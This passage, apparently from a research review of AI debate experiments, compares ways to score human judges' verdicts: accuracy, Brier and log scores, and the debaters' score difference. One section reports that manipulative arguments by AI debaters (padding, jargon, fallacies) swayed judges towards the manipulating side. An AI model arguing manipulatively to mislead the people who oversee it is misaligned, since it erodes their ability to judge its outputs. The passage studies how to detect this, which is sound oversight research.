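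Suppose two judges always accept the adviser's answer, one with 75% confidence and the other with 60%. They are equally accurate, and neither can tell a good answer from a bad one, but their Brier scores depend on how often the adviser is right. If the adviser is right 75% of the time, the scores are 0.19 and 0.21, so the more confident judge scores better. If the adviser is right half of the time, as in consultancy, the scores are 0.31 and 0.26, so the less confident judge scores better.

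A judge can appear to have learned something just by trusting an adviser more. In the freelancer experiment, participants became more confident in the system's answers after doing their own research, including the answers that were wrong. Suppose an adviser is right 75% of the time, and a judge's confidence in its answers rises from 60% to 80% on every question. The judge's Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.19, even though the judge is no better at catching errors. To rule this out, researchers have to report confidence separately for questions the adviser got right and questions it got wrong. Assigned debate largely avoids the problem because one debater always defends each answer, but open debate, where one side argues for the answer it prefers, does not.

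### Accuracy among confident verdicts

Another way to use confidence is to keep only the verdicts with confidence above some threshold and measure how often they are right. This suits a developer who can send the remaining questions to an expert. It assumes only that higher ratings go with more accurate verdicts, not that a rating of 80 means an 80% chance of being right.

In Khan and colleagues' static debates, discarding verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy from 88% to 94%. The discarded verdicts must therefore have been right about 77% of the time, so less confident verdicts were less accurate but still well above chance. Judges in debates tended to be underconfident. Debate was more accurate than consultancy at every confidence threshold.

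Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern, though overall accuracy was much lower, at 61.3% for judges pooled from the debate and group discussion conditions. Accuracy was 74.0% among judges with a confidence of at least 75 and 75.0% among those with at least 85, so raising the threshold discarded more verdicts for almost no gain in accuracy. The higher-threshold group contained 27.6% of the judges, or about 60 people if the percentages are exact, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 86% for its accuracy.

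A study using detective stories found the opposite. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to each read one AI debate about who had committed a crime. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of the story had often thought that person guilty. Most of the debates contained a manipulation on one side: extra length, technical jargon, a logical fallacy or repeated use of facts stated at the start. Judges rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and fewer than half of the 107 who chose 6 or 7 were right.

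| Study and condition | Verdicts kept | Share kept | Accuracy of all verdicts | Accuracy of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, static debate | 75% confidence or more | 65% | 88% | 94% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debate | 95% or more | – | 84% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate and discussion | 85 or more out of 100 | 28% | 61% | 75% |
| Liu and colleagues, all debates | 6 or 7 out of 7 | 29% | about 52% | under 50% |

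The most confident judges in the last row, which covers the detective study, may have been no less accurate than the rest. Judges in that study were right only about 52% of the time overall, and with 107 people the margin of error is more than 9 points. Their confidence carried little or no information about accuracy, so a confidence threshold would have discarded 71% of the verdicts without making the remaining ones more accurate.

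There were also only four stories, and among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on one to 29% on another. If a story leads most readers to the wrong suspect, many will be confident and wrong, and four stories are too few to say how common that is. The small number of stories also weakens Liu and colleagues' finding that judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that side spoke second. Each story kept its speaking order in every version of the debate, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in the two easier stories, so the difference could come from the stories instead of the order.

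The incentives also differed. Liu and colleagues paid judges a bonus for the right verdict but nothing for well-judged confidence, which judges reported on a scale without probabilities. Michael and colleagues ranked judges publicly by a proper scoring rule and showed them before each decision what they would earn depending on which answer was correct. Even so, these judges were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident, so feedback and a good incentive didn't eliminate overconfidence.

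The study's main result is that manipulated arguments shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them. Overall accuracy could not have detected this shift, because half of the manipulations supported the culprit's accuser and half supported the other side, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancel. Liu and colleagues instead counted how often judges chose the side that used manipulation. Each extra point on the confidence scale went with 19% higher odds of choosing that side, though this estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048).

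Counting only verdicts above a confidence threshold can cause a ceiling effect too. If the practical limit on accuracy for questions like Khan and colleagues' is about 97%, and confident verdicts are already 94% accurate, a better protocol can gain only about 3 points. The same threshold can also keep a larger share of one protocol's verdicts than another's, so it is fairer to compare equal shares, such as the most confident half of each.

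Initial confidence might also predict who benefits from debate. Carro and colleagues found that less confident judges gained about 4 points more accuracy than confident ones, but the difference wasn't significant. In Rahman and colleagues' study, final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy by 20 points among judges with low initial confidence, 10 among those with moderate confidence and 7 among those with strong confidence. The 20-point difference is based on only 30 debates and 55 consultancies, and its margin of error is about 20 points. Unsure judges are also likely to gain more simply because they start with more wrong answers.

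### Scores for the debaters

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer the agent score difference to accuracy. It measures an AI system's advantage from arguing for the truth, and it is also graded. Under Michael and colleagues' scoring rule, for example, each debater earns the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally places on that debater's answer. If the judge ends at 80% on the true answer, the honest debater earns −0.32, the dishonest one earns −2.32, and the difference is 2. If the judge ends at 80% on the false answer, the difference is −2.

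With this rule, the difference equals the judge's log-odds on the truth, the same quantity that Recchia and colleagues averaged. Unlike accuracy and the Brier score, it doesn't flatten out near certainty, so in principle it is good for measuring improvements near a ceiling.

Average log-odds are not a proper score. A judge who is right 80% of the time gets an average difference of 1.2 by stating 80% confidence in every verdict and 4.0 by stating 99%, despite having learned nothing more. Anyone who is right more than half the time can raise this average without limit by exaggerating their confidence. Rahman and colleagues' measure of confidence towards the truth has the same flaw, though its scale stops at 100.

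Whether that is a flaw depends on what the score is used for. A judge who is usually right but exaggerates their confidence rewards honest debaters more, on average, than a cautious judge does. That effect belongs in an estimate of how strongly a training method favours honesty. But the same score is not evidence that the judge understands the questions better.

### Which outcome should come first

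Accuracy should be the primary outcome when the verdict itself will be used, for instance when training rewards the debater the judge picks. It is also the safer choice when judges rate their confidence on an unexplained scale, when different people judge each protocol, or when accuracy in the comparison condition is below about 80%. Below that level, a graded score improves sensitivity only moderately, and only if judges report their confidence well. A larger sample can provide the same gain with fewer assumptions.

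A proper score is most useful when judges are about 90% accurate or better under both protocols and the same trained judges use both. The judges should be able to state probabilities above 95%, and their rewards should depend on the score. The Brier score is the better default because a few extreme verdicts can't dominate it. The log score makes sense if confident errors are especially harmful, or if debaters' rewards depend on the same logarithm. A proper score should also be the main measure, at any level of accuracy, when someone will act on the probabilities themselves.

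If the plan is to accept confident verdicts and refer the rest to an expert, accuracy on a fixed share of verdicts, the most confident ones, fits that use directly. Agent score difference should be the primary measure in a study of debaters' incentives. Expected calibration error should never be the primary measure, because a judge can score very well on it by saying 50% every time.

When the Brier score improves and accuracy doesn't, decomposing the score helps show whether it is more sensitive than accuracy or reflects a change in something else. A gain in resolution means that judges' confidence has become better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, which accuracy could have missed. If only calibration error falls, judges may just have become less overconfident, which is useful but isn't evidence that debate helped them find the answer.

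Researchers need to choose which outcome to test before they see the results. If debate has no effect and a study tests two outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one appears significant can approach 10%. A pilot can show which outcome varies less relative to the expected gain. The main study can then name one outcome in advance as the test and report both.
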